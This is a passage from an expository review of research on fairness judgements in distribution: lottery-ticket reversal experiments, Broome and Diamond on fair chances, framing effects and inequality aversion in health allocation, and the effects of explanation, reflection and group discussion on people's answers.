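Participants equalized the overall chances in 66% of their original divisions but in only 16% of their plans, while 57% of the plans split the blue tickets evenly. In at least 23% of decisions (66 plus 57, minus 100), therefore, the participant first equalized the overall chances and then planned an even split of the blue tickets. The plans closely matched the final divisions of other people, who could revise after they learned that blue had won. Of those final divisions, including unchanged ones, 53% split the blue tickets evenly and 15% equalized the overall chances.

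The planning task also comes closer to a distributive reversal in the strict sense. After a draw, people know more and the red tickets are worthless, so a new division may simply be a response to new facts. In the planning task, people gave both answers before the draw, with the same information. Their first answer gives B the prize if any of B's blue tickets wins, but their plan would give A half of the blue tickets in that same event.

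Because people planned the switch, it can't be only an impulse that arises once some tickets have lost, but it could still be a mistake. Andreoni and colleagues distinguish two ways someone who follows the rule may be naive. She may not have worked out that her plan favours the household with more red tickets. Or she may understand this but consider only the blue tickets when she makes her plan, without a good reason for leaving out the red ones.

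A simpler version of the experiment suggests that poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the reversals. 61 people divided the $10 itself, and a coin toss decided whether their division or the computer's would apply. If the computer gives A $8 and B $2, for example, a participant can equalize the average amounts by giving A $2 and B $8. If she then learns that the coin has selected her division and changes it to $5 each, A's average rises from $5 to $6.50. People switched from equal averages to an even split in 26% of cases, compared with 44% in the ticket version. In another 26%, they chose the even split both times, which makes sense for someone who wants the families to receive equal amounts and doesn't care about equal chances.

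Nobody showed the participants the overall odds that their two answers produced. They had plenty of chances to notice that they had switched, but not that switching gave one household a better overall chance than the other. That chance was up to three times as high when the computer had given that household all ten red tickets. So the experiments don't establish that the reversal survives when people know their judgements conflict.

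A researcher could fill this gap by describing two complete plans to participants before the draw. Under one, B keeps all the blue tickets whatever happens, and each household has a 50% chance. Under the other, the households share the blue tickets equally if blue wins, so A has a 75% chance and B has 25%. Since so many participants said they wanted equal chances, some would probably abandon the second plan once they saw these figures. If a participant kept it and explained that she must treat the households equally whenever she acts, her choice would much more plausibly reflect a considered value.

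If the switch reflects a value, acting on it can do harm when other people expect it. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. Before anyone falls ill, it may seem fair enough to let everyone buy cover at a reasonable price. If some people decline it and then fall ill, insurers may charge them prohibitive prices, and the public may want a law against this. But healthy people who expect such a law have less reason to buy insurance. The Kenyan families couldn't respond to the participants' plans in this way, so the experiment left out one of the main reasons for wanting a commitment.

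### When two options are the same option

The two answers conflict only if leaving all the blue tickets with B is the same option before and after the draw. The first version of the working paper, by Andreoni and colleagues, describes someone who thinks these are different options. For her, fairness is a property of actions, not of outcomes, so she can accept that two acts have the same consequences and still deny that they are ethically equivalent.

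The economist Peter Diamond raised a closely related problem in 1967, in reply to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. As Segal explains in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He also assumed that society prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one. It follows that a lottery's value to society is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

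Diamond asked what this implies when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, such as a kidney. Let *w* be the value to society if either of them receives it. The value of tossing a coin is then

½*w* + ½*w* = *w*

This equals the value of giving the kidney to one of them without a toss. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Diamond concluded that the sure-thing principle, which underlies this calculation, may suit a person's choices for herself but not society's choices between people. The same calculation applies to the lottery tickets. If a win for A is as good as a win for B, every division of the tickets has the same expected value, so someone who strictly prefers equal chances can't be ranking divisions by expected value.

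The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), defends expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. A patient who loses a fair coin toss and one who never gets a chance both go without a kidney, but only the second is treated unfairly. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that Broome thinks fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally, so whether one person has been treated fairly depends on how others have been treated. If the unfairness lowers the value of an outcome by *c*, handing over the kidney without a toss is worth *w* − *c* and tossing the coin is still worth *w*, so preferring the toss is consistent with the theory.

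Another response is to count chances as valuable in themselves. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that one claim about their value can help explain both the preference for a lottery and Ellsberg's puzzle about how people choose between gambles.

A participant who switches could use Broome's method too. She could say that leaving all the blue tickets with B after a blue win unfairly denies A a chance that she could give. B could reply, as the mother does to Ben, that A already had a chance, with ten red tickets, and lost it when blue won.

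Her rule also has the awkward implication that she should redivide the tickets whenever she learns more about which one won. Suppose she splits the blue tickets evenly and then learns that the winning ticket is among A's five. By the same reasoning, she should share those five between the households as evenly as she can. A lottery could then never settle anything until the last piece of news arrived. She could avoid this by saying that an even split is fair only the first time she learns something, but she would need a reason for stopping there.

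A more general objection is that if every distinction between options counts, however fine, no pattern of choices can be inconsistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could say that A offered beside B is a different option from A offered beside C. Exley and Kessler's workers could say that losing 20 cents in small tokens is a different outcome from losing 20 cents in large ones.

Broome replies that a difference between outcomes counts only if it can justify preferring one to the other. The type of token fails this test, but a fair chance passes it, because people with equal claims can reasonably complain if they don't get one. But then we can't judge whether someone is consistent without first deciding which differences are worth caring about.

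Broome uses this point against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person making it. On this view, a difference matters if she really cares about it, which a researcher can investigate by checking whether it affects her other choices. This test is more practical than deciding what she ought to care about, but it accepts even a sincere preference for one kind of token.

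In a 1993 paper, the economist Amartya Sen showed that a choice may also reasonably depend on what else is available. Suppose a guest wants an apple but is too polite to take the last one. She takes nothing if the bowl holds one apple, but takes one if it holds two. Adding a second apple has changed her choice between the first apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent until we know her reason. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without considering the person's aims and values.

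People may have a similar reason to change their judgement in the neighbour dispute. An equal split of $500 each can seem fair on its own but wasteful when the neighbours could have had $600 and $800, which is $400 more in total. Someone who changes her judgement for this reason is responding to what the neighbours gave up. If evaluability explains the change instead, the second settlement only helps her judge what $500 is worth.

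An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing all participants both settlements and asking them to rate the equal split. Half would learn that the neighbours could have chosen the $600 and $800 settlement. The other half would learn that it came from a similar dispute elsewhere and was never available to these neighbours. If the figures only help people judge the money, both groups should give similar ratings. If people object to turning down a better settlement, the first group should rate the equal split lower.

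## Explaining the trade-off between total health and equal health

A researcher can also explain what is lost by choosing each option. The most developed experiments of this kind concern health. The programme that adds the most healthy years in total may add them mainly for people who are already healthy, so narrowing the gap in health may mean accepting a smaller total. Health economists ask the public how much of the total they would give up to narrow the gap, because a health service can use the answers when it compares programmes.

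### Answers that depend on the question

Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked potential jurors, ethicists and specialists in medical decisions to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer, one more cost-effective than the other. In this line of research, most people preferred giving a less effective test to everyone on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, over giving a more effective test to half of them. Far fewer preferred the less effective test when it would not reach everyone.

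In *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001) followed this up by giving people several scenarios and varying how much of the population each test would cover. People favoured the more widely distributed test more strongly when it covered the whole population than when it covered only half.

Suppose a state can save 100 lives by testing all its enrollees or 110 by giving half of them a better test. If we also count the enrollees of an equally large neighbouring state, the first test reaches half of the population and the second a quarter, but each still saves as many lives as before. Someone could still defend a special preference for full coverage on the grounds that no patient is then turned away, but they would have to explain why only patients within the state should count.

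Even whether a rule is worded in terms of who will "receive" treatment or who will "not receive" it can affect how fair people think it is. In *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*, Gamliel and Peer (2010) told students about 50 patients who needed heart transplants and a hospital that expected 25 hearts. Some students rated rules for choosing the 25 who would receive a heart, while others rated equivalent rules for choosing the 25 who would not. For example, giving hearts to those who have waited longest is the same as refusing those who have waited least. Other groups answered the same questions about lung transplants or AIDS vaccinations, for a total of 210 students across all groups.

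The students rated merit (how far patients were responsible for their illness), need and waiting time as fairer criteria when the question was about who would receive treatment than in the other version. For lung transplants, waiting time scored 5.48 out of 7 in the first version and 4.33 in the other. A random draw scored about the same in both, at 4.70 and 4.48.

Ratings of the draw hardly changed between versions while ratings of the other rules did, so the ranking could change. Students considering who would receive an AIDS vaccination rated need fairer than the draw, by 5.17 to 4.43, while those considering who would not receive one rated the draw fairer than need, by 4.87 to 4.37. This is a distributive reversal between two groups' averages, though with 30 students in each group it could be chance. In a second experiment, 230 students each judged a single rule. Waiting time was again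 rated fairer in the positive version, merit was rated fairer in that version only for hearts, and ratings of the draw still didn't change. No student saw both versions, so we don't know how many would have kept different ratings after noticing that the same patients get the hearts.

Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?*, tested the kind of question economists use to measure how much people care about health inequality. They told people that the richest fifth of the English population live 74 years in full health on average and the poorest fifth 62. Programme A would add seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three years for the richest and an amount for the poorest that fell from seven years to three over five successive choices. In the last choice, the poorest gain three years under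 either programme and the richest gain four fewer under B, so anyone who still prefers B is levelling down.

The researchers put this question to 52 people in discussion groups in York and 83 people online. The answers changed little when the researchers cut the gains from years to hours, or when they expressed the same small gains as thousands of years for the whole group instead of hours per person. So the choice of units did not have the strong effect on judgements about health gains that Evers and colleagues found with points and dollars.

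Answers shifted clearly away from equality when the discussion groups considered a concrete example, reminder letters for bowel cancer screening, instead of an unnamed programme (p = 0.001 in a test on the whole range of answers). The share who gave the poorest absolute priority or levelled down fell by 19 percentage points, though that fall could be chance (p = 0.08). The concrete question always came last, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. The letters may also have led people to think that those who ignore a reminder are partly responsible for the result, which is a new reason rather than a better understanding of the old ones.

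### The York experiment

Neither a concrete example nor a change of units explains the trade-off. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E-learning and health inequality aversion*, tried two ways of doing so, because they suspected that many people who seemed to care only about equality had overlooked the total. They used the same two groups and the same Programme A, which leaves the richest fifth with 81 healthy years and the poorest with 65. Participants compared it with seven versions of Programme B:

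| Pair | Years B adds for the richest and the poorest | Sum of the two gains (10 under A) | Gap that remains (16 under A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 and 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 13 |

Participants could choose A, choose B or call them equally good. Most people who start with B will switch to A at some point as B gets worse, and Cookson and colleagues inferred one of five principles from where they switch:

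- A *pro-rich* person prefers A in the first or second pair, although A adds no more health in total there and leaves a wider gap.
- A *health maximizer* always takes the larger total and is indifferent in the second pair.
- A *weighted prioritarian* gives extra weight to the poorest but still gives some to the richest, and switches to A between the third pair and the sixth.
- A *maximin* person looks only at the poorest, so she is indifferent in the sixth pair and takes A in the seventh.
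- An *extreme egalitarian* still prefers B in the sixth pair, which is levelling down. Some also prefer B in the seventh, where both groups do worse than under A.

Cookson and colleagues call the last two groups strict egalitarians. The term therefore covers some people who don't level down.

Sixty members of the public came to one of two Saturday events in 2014. Everyone first heard a presentation about health inequality and answered questions about the welfare state. The researchers randomly assigned half to a paper questionnaire and half to an interactive one, in which people moved a slider and saw what each position meant for total health and for the gap in health. Both groups then watched an animated debate between characters who defended different principles, worked through a booklet about it, and answered the questionnaire again. The researchers excluded one person who had clearly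 misunderstood the question, which left 59.

The debate and the slider are different kinds of explanation. The debate gave people reasons for and against each principle, while the slider showed them the consequences of an answer without arguing for any. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Principle | Paper, before the video | Paper, after the video | Interactive, before the video |
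|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rich | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Health maximizer | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted prioritarian | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Strict egalitarian | 22 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 29 | 29 | 30 |

In the paper group, strict egalitarian answers fell from 75.9% to 20.7% after the video, so at least 16 of the 22 people who had given such answers abandoned them. In the interactive group, only 23.3% gave such answers before the video, and the video made no clear difference.

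The table doesn't separate levelling down from maximin. But the median participant in the paper group was an extreme egalitarian before the video, so at least 15 of the 29 levelled down at that point. At most six did so afterwards.

### How much concern for the poorest remained

Economists often express such answers with a formula that Anthony Atkinson published in 1970 to measure inequality. In this formula, an extra year of health is worth less the more health a person already has. If someone expects *h* healthy years, one more year counts in proportion to *h*^(−ε), where ε measures aversion to inequality. A year for the poorest fifth is then worth

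(74/62)^ε

times as much as a year for the richest fifth. If ε is zero, the two years count equally. As ε grows, the formula approaches maximin. No value of ε recommends levelling down, because a year for the richest always counts for something.

A person's switching point determines ε. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and B when B would add 4.5 years for the poorest. She then regards 81 and 65 healthy years as exactly as good as 77 and 66.5, and ε has to satisfy

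81^(1−ε) + 65^(1−ε) = 77^(1−ε) + 66.5^(1−ε)

The solution is about 5.4, the median that Cookson and colleagues report for the interactive group. At that value, a year for the poorest is worth (74/62)^5.4, or about 2.6, times as much as a year for the richest. In the paper group after the video, the median switching point was 3.5 years, which gives an ε of 10.9 and makes a year for the poorest worth about 7 times as much.

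A rough calculation without the formula leads to the same conclusion. Someone who switches at 4.5 years would take four years from the richest to give the poorest an extra 1.5 years, a rate of nearly three to one. Someone who switches at 3.5 years would take four years to give an extra half a year, or eight to one.

The paper gives the interactive group's median switching point as 5 years. This is probably a mistake, because Ali and colleagues' published conversion table pairs 5 years with a weight of 2 and 4.5 years with a weight of 2.6. Either weight shows strong concern for the worse-off.

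So most people in the paper group stopped levelling down but still cared about equality. The change of category also overstates the shift for the median participant, whose switching point rose from 2.5 years or less to 3.5. Before the video, this participant was willing to take healthy years from the richest even when the poorest gained nothing, and afterwards was still willing to take eight for every one that the poorest gained.

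### Whether the explanation or something else changed the answers

Cookson and colleagues had no group that answered the paper questionnaire twice without watching the video. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, with more practice or time to think. They could also talk among themselves while they answered, and a facilitator was there to help. The video may well have caused most of the change, since 16 of 22 is a lot, but the experiment can't show how much.

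The debate was not evenly balanced either. The character who defended a mixture of principles was labelled "pragmatic" and spoke last and longest, and most of the paper group ended up with a mixture. The extreme egalitarian was labelled "Socialist", which may have put off people who accept large differences in income but not in length of life. On the other hand, he spoke first and was the only one to speak twice. Randomising the labels and speaking order would show how much they mattered.

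The interactive questionnaire avoids these problems but has another. Its slider started at the pro-rich end, and eight of the 30 people who used it (26.7%) gave pro-rich answers, while nobody in the paper group did. A clearer view of the consequences seems unlikely to make people prefer a programme that widens the gap without adding any health in total, so some of the eight probably didn't move the slider far enough. Even if all eight would otherwise have been strict egalitarians, the interactive group would have had only 15 out of 30, compared with 22 out of 29 in the paper group. The slider's starting position can therefore explain at most about half of the difference.

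The opening presentation may have had the opposite effect. People who have just heard a talk on health inequality may assume that the researchers want egalitarian answers. If so, some people in the paper group first gave answers that were more egalitarian than their own views, and the video only undid that effect.

Cookson and colleagues also didn't ask people to explain their answers, so we can't tell whether those who gave up levelling down had noticed the lost years for the first time, had found an argument persuasive, or had followed the character who seemed most reasonable. Only noticing the lost years would clearly correct an error. The researchers write that the values they elicited are "not necessarily 'better' or 'closer to the truth'" than those from ordinary questionnaires, and claim only that the high share of strict egalitarians in earlier surveys may not be a stable finding.

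### Is levelling down a mistake?

In a representative Spanish survey from 2004, 558 of 973 people chose to give two extra years to the lower social group and none to the higher, rather than two extra years to both. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, cite this result and ask whether such answers come from confusion. They gave 495 people in Britain and the United States a series of choices like those in York. In the last choice, one programme gave both rich and poor less than the other programme did but left a smaller gap between them. When the programmes treated an unnamed condition, 36.2% of people levelled down by choosing the programme with the smaller gap, compared with 26.4% when the programmes distributed scarce COVID-19 medicines.

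Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is better evidence that a concrete setting reduces levelling down than the bowel cancer question is. It also counts against the idea that people level down out of anger or spite, since an emotive subject should then have increased levelling down. A separate measure of "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for anything else, did not predict who levelled down, but it was not very reliable.

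People who levelled down were much more likely to contradict themselves elsewhere in the series, which is evidence of confusion. Part of this link comes from the definition of a contradiction. Someone who levels down in the last choice is consistent only if she favoured the poor in all four earlier choices, whereas someone who doesn't level down can stop favouring the poor at any point and still be consistent. But anyone who answers at random will level down about half the time, so some of the people who levelled down must have been confused.

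Confusion probably does not explain all of it. Participants also estimated how long rich and poor people live, and those who thought the gap was larger were more likely to be consistent extreme egalitarians, as we would expect if they cared about the gap. Over a quarter of participants levelled down even when the question was about a pandemic they were living through.

Comerford and colleagues suggest that a sincere person may believe inequality itself causes suffering. This reason has limited force in the York questions, because the figures are years in full health, which already include any damage that inequality does to health. She would have to think the remaining harm, such as humiliation or resentment, is worse than the poorest losing one healthy year and the richest losing four. She could hold that view, but then she should care much less about the gap if the two groups lived in different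 countries and never met, and we can test whether she does.

Alternatively, people may divide the gains equally without considering the final lifespans. In York's sixth pair, Programme B adds three years for each group, which looks fair at a glance, as 20 tokens each did in Exley and Kessler's experiments. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures in their questionnaire showed the gains but not the resulting lifespans. A person who chose B for this reason would not be trying to narrow the gap, and seeing lifespans of 77 and 65 years beside 81 and 65 might change her mind.

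Cookson and colleagues propose a different change, leaving out how long each group lives now. Giving the richest three more years instead of seven looks like a failure to help them when people know their current lifespan. If people aren't told it, a lifespan of 77 years instead of 81 may look more like a harm, and fewer people might accept it.

### Later studies

*Health inequality aversion, e-learning interventions, and personality tests* (2019) reports a classroom experiment at the University of the Philippines with 99 students who had taken some economics. It adapted the York design, and the explanations again changed people's answers, but most remained averse to inequality. This supports the general pattern in a very different country, though economics students have already met the case for efficiency. According to the abstract, the aim was to find out whether the explanations could "correct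 or help mitigate inequality aversion". Cookson and colleagues aimed more narrowly at the refusal to make any trade-off. A concern for equality should not be treated as an error unless someone first shows that it is one.

Recent Canadian research suggests that a concrete setting does not always reduce extreme answers. For *Measuring Aversion to Income-Related Health Inequality in Canada*, Iragorri, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,000 people for each of three experiments. They classed 54% as egalitarian when the question was about vaccination, 55% for prevention and 57% for a generic programme. Differences this small could be due to chance, even in samples many times larger than those in York. The bowel cancer letters may have had their effect because they raised the issue of personal responsibility, and the COVID-19 question because it described real shortages.

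*Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and dosReis, 2025) included instructional videos in an online survey of American adults. The median ε was 12.1, slightly higher than in York after the video. Strong aversion to inequality is evidently common among people who have watched an explanation, but the survey didn't test the videos, so it can't show what difference they made.

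Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, gave 337 people in Britain much fuller feedback. Participants used sliders to divide a budget among three imaginary people who would benefit from it by different amounts, while the screen displayed each person's health, the total and the largest gap. They had a tutorial first and a minimum time for each decision. Nobody simply maximized total health, and more than three quarters gave larger amounts to people who benefited less. The median ε was 3.2, which at York's lifespans would make a year for the poorest worth about 1.8 times as much as a year for the richest. Participants had to spend the whole budget and couldn't throw health away, so we can learn from the experiment about concern for the worse-off but not about levelling down.

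*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (2026) reports the largest recent test of understanding. Robson, Harlass and Brück presented York's seven pairs to 1,101 adults, first with unnamed groups and then with the richest and poorest fifths. Like Stanovich and West, they used the correlational method. They tested everyone's understanding of the graphs and the task, then compared the answers of people who did well with those of people who did badly.

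Among respondents whose answers fitted one of the principles, the share who chose B in all seven pairs fell from 19.8% in the group with the poorest-quality responses to 4.9% in the group with the best. The share who chose A in all seven fell from 18.3% to 1.1%. Better understanding therefore went with fewer extreme answers of both kinds, as we would expect if many of them came from people who ticked the same box every time. One of the quality checks was an extra question meant to detect violations of monotonicity, the principle that more health for someone never makes things worse. If it also flagged people who sincerely favoured levelling down, the check itself caused part of the fall in all-B answers.

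Of the 472 people whose responses passed all the checks, 13.8% still levelled down when the groups had no names, and 73.1% were weighted prioritarians. The median ε was 5.4, the same as in York's interactive group, and 88% would give up some total health for a more equal distribution. The researchers gave no lesson in rival principles, yet most people who understood the task held the view that the York participants moved towards. This makes it less likely that the York result came only from a persuasive video.

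Screening out poor responses excludes some groups more than others, a problem that explaining the task avoids. The Dutch researchers set aside 629 people, more than half of the sample, and those who did badly tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Weighting the remaining responses by age, sex and education can't recover the views of people who differ in other ways. The people most likely to find the questions hard were also more likely to belong to the poorer group whose health was at stake, and explaining the task to them gives researchers a better chance of learning what they think.

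## Thinking longer and talking it over

People can also reconsider a judgement without instruction from a researcher, by thinking about the question for longer or by discussing it with others who face it.

### Time to think

If private reflection removes errors, it should do so for people who reflect for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), collected answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question described a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people and offered two programmes:

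- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody.

Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people die under Programme A. A similar question concerned a nuclear accident. On whichever question they saw first, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people saved, and 79% did when the options mentioned people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. If the two groups of philosophers were alike, and ignoring chance variation, at least 47% of philosophers would choose differently under the two wordings.

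The researchers told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 77 seconds on the first question, compared with 45 for the others, but the wording affected both groups about equally. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on framing effects were no less affected by the wording, though there were too few of them to rule out a modest advantage.

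This has the form of a distributive reversal, because the same lives are at stake under both wordings and the majority preference changes. However, the choice is mainly about risk. If Programme A saved 200 people at random, everyone would have a one-in-four chance of survival under either programme.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and read the number of deaths the same way. In that case, the two wordings would carry different information, and switching choices between them could be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question, where each participant saw the opposite wording, but the answers there were closer to an even split. Seeing the other wording reduced the effect more than an instruction to imagine it did, though some people may have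 just repeated their first choice.

Participants also judged pairs of "trolley problems", in which killing one person saves five, and the instruction to reflect affected their answers. Of those told to reflect, 39% gave both problems in a pair the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But reflection didn't reduce the effect of the order in which they saw the problems. Overall, 45% of those who saw the push first rated pushing someone in front of a runaway boxcar the same as diverting it towards someone, compared with 24% of those who saw the diversion first. These problems concern when it is permissible to kill, not how to share something out.

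Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried delays of 40 or 60 seconds, rather than fifteen, and three other ways to encourage careful thought. They promised some people double pay for the "right" answer, told others that they would have to explain their answers in detail, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first. Over five experiments, about 1,800 people judged philosophical cases, none about distribution. One case asked whether a woman who reads the correct time from a broken clock knows what time it is.

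Kneer and colleagues made 18 comparisons with people who received no encouragement and report that answers changed in two. Their figures support only one of these changes, since the one among people who had to give reasons could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The other followed the promise of double pay and moved people further from the answer most philosophers give. In an earlier experiment on the same case, the promise had seemed to do the opposite. The experiments give little reason to expect large effects, though they could have missed small ones.

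*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) concerns another of these cases, in which people are more willing to say that someone knew about a side effect if it was harmful than if it was beneficial. The researchers showed participants both versions together, tested how reflective participants were, and explained the effect to them. They say their findings challenge the view that the asymmetry is an error. The same three steps would suit a study of reversals in judgements of fair distribution.

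If private reflection changes so few judgements of any kind, people probably keep their mistaken judgements nearly as often as the ones that express their values, so the fact that someone keeps a judgement after reflection is weak evidence that it expresses a value.

### Reasons that follow the judgement

An error can survive reflection because a person who looks for reasons to support her answer will usually find some. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed that people can find reasons even for answers they never gave. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news.

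The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a slip of paper covered some of the statements on its first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to do so. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two reversed ones.

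Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme views were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than others.

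These questions were not about fair shares, but the result matters because the test of a considered value requires a person to be able to give a reason. Suppose Elena rates the equal settlement in the neighbour dispute higher and explains that neighbours should be treated alike. If her answer sheet had shown a higher rating for the unequal settlement, she might have explained just as fluently that it leaves both neighbours better off. Her explanation would then be poor evidence that she holds either view.

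Researchers could estimate how often this happens by secretly swapping the answers of a random subset of participants before asking for their reasons, and telling everyone about the swap afterwards. A ready explanation should be given little weight if half of those whose answers were swapped defended a judgement they had not made, and more weight if nearly all of them objected.

Giving a reason may also change what a person thinks. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that in earlier studies people came to like an option more after mistakenly accepting it as their choice. A researcher who asks for reasons before pointing out a conflict may therefore strengthen answers that were partly accidental. A better study would vary the order and see whether more reversals survive when people give their reasons first.

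Hall and colleagues also suggest, more generously, that people who defend the opposite view may be showing flexibility on a complicated issue. Someone who sees good arguments on both sides can defend either sincerely, but then she may have no settled view for further reflection to uncover.

### Before and after a discussion

Kneer and colleagues deliberately tested a thin kind of reflection that requires only attention and effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks a questioner also has to talk to people, vary the examples and draw out the implications of their answers.

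Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue in *Choosing Justice* that a person reasoning alone about fairness can't put aside her own interests or fully appreciate what matters to people with different lives. A discussion could help her do both in a way that another minute of thinking alone would not.

The clearest evidence about distribution comes from *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, 1999). Sixty patients from two general practices in York met twice, a fortnight apart, in groups of five to seven. After a short opening discussion, each person filled in a questionnaire alone. The groups then discussed the questionnaire and several choices between patients, and at the end of the second meeting people answered some of the questions again. The moderators made sure everyone could speak but did not aim to provide new information.

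In one question, participants judged whether patients with each of 21 characteristics, such as being young, disabled or a smoker, should have higher, lower or the same priority. They kept 78% of their answers. They moved 105 answers to "the same priority" and only 17 away from it. At first, about half of them wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority, but by the end many no longer did.

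Participants also answered a more general question about what priority to give people who are largely responsible for their own illness. The number in favour of equal priority hardly changed, from 40 at the start to 39 at the end, but 18 of the 60 participants changed their answers. Nine moved from equal to lower priority and six moved the other way, so comparing only the totals would have missed nearly all of the changes.

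The general and specific answers also became more similar. At the start, 28% of participants wanted lower priority for people responsible for their own illness, but about half wanted lower priority for smokers. At the end, 35% wanted it in general and about a third wanted it for people who smoke or drink heavily, judging from separate figures for participants who smoked and those who didn't. Discussion may have led people to apply their general view more evenly, but the similar totals don't show that individuals became more consistent.

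The shift to equal priority is harder to interpret. Dolan and colleagues think people became more reluctant to make clear-cut decisions because they recognised how complicated the choices were. If so, some people who chose "the same priority" may have been declining to judge rather than endorsing equality. A separate "I can't decide" option would have shown how many. The study also had no comparison group answering twice without a discussion, so some of the changes may have come from the two-week interval or from seeing the questions before.

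Discussion can also show researchers what people assumed when they answered. In *A qualitative study of the extent to which health gain matters*, Dolan and Cookson report that many answers given in discussions with 60 people depended on factors the questions hadn't mentioned. Participants thought equal access should come before the greatest total benefit, as long as the treatments were effective enough. Someone with that rule might favour equal access in one survey and the greater benefit in another, where the widely available treatment barely works. Both answers follow from her rule, but they would look inconsistent to a reader who didn't know about the condition.

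Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before members knew their own shares. John Rawls had argued that people in such a position would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, and John Harsanyi that they would maximize the group's total or average welfare. The groups agreed, and most chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

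Their agreement doesn't show that discussion changed anyone's judgement of what is fair. A minimum income appeals to people who worry about the poor, and a high average to people who worry about waste. If each member had privately ranked the combination of the two first or second, the group could have agreed on it without anyone changing their ranking. People may also accept a decision they still think is wrong. *Solidarity and cost management* cites earlier research in which deliberation made people more willing to abide by group decisions even when they had chosen differently.

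### Why a discussion changes minds

Talking does not always remove the influence of wording. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) found that conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of how political leaders presented an issue, while conversations among people with a common perspective made no difference to it.

This is encouraging, but if a framing effect disappears, that doesn't show that people reached a better judgement. Suppose 60% of people who hear one description of a policy support it, compared with 40% of people who hear another, and after the two groups talk together, support is 50% in both. The difference has gone because everyone has now heard both descriptions. It would also have gone if both groups had settled at 40% or 60%, and only their reasons could help us decide which result was an improvement.

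A discussion can change a judgement in at least four ways. A participant in the York groups might have learned a fact about smoking and illness. She might have heard an argument she had not considered, perhaps that a health service shouldn't judge how people live. She might have gone along with the group because most of them disagreed with her. What she heard would also have depended on who was in the room. The figures for smokers and non-smokers imply that about a quarter of participants smoked, so a typical group would have included one or two, and it is harder to say in front of a smoker that smokers should wait longer for treatment.

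An ordinary comparison of answers before and after a discussion can't separate these influences, but other designs can:

| Possible cause | Design | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Give half of the groups all the relevant facts before the first questionnaire | Fewer people in those groups change their answers |
| New arguments | Have other people read the arguments alone, without seeing who or how many made them | Readers change as much as people who took part |
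| Conformity | Show other people only how a group voted, and collect some answers aloud and others in private | People follow the vote without hearing reasons, or agree more in public than in private |
| The mix of people | Assign people at random to groups with similar or differing first answers | Answers change more in one kind of group |

The designs work best together, because a mixed group also brings more arguments. Suppose that 100 people with a distributive reversal take part in each of three conditions. Ten drop it after only answering twice, 25 after reading an anonymous transcript of a discussion, and 40 after joining a discussion. If we ignore chance, the facts and arguments account for about 15 of the 40 changes, and being in the group accounts for another 15. The other ten would have happened if people had only answered twice. The video debate in York was close to the transcript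 condition, because it presented arguments that nobody in the room had to make.

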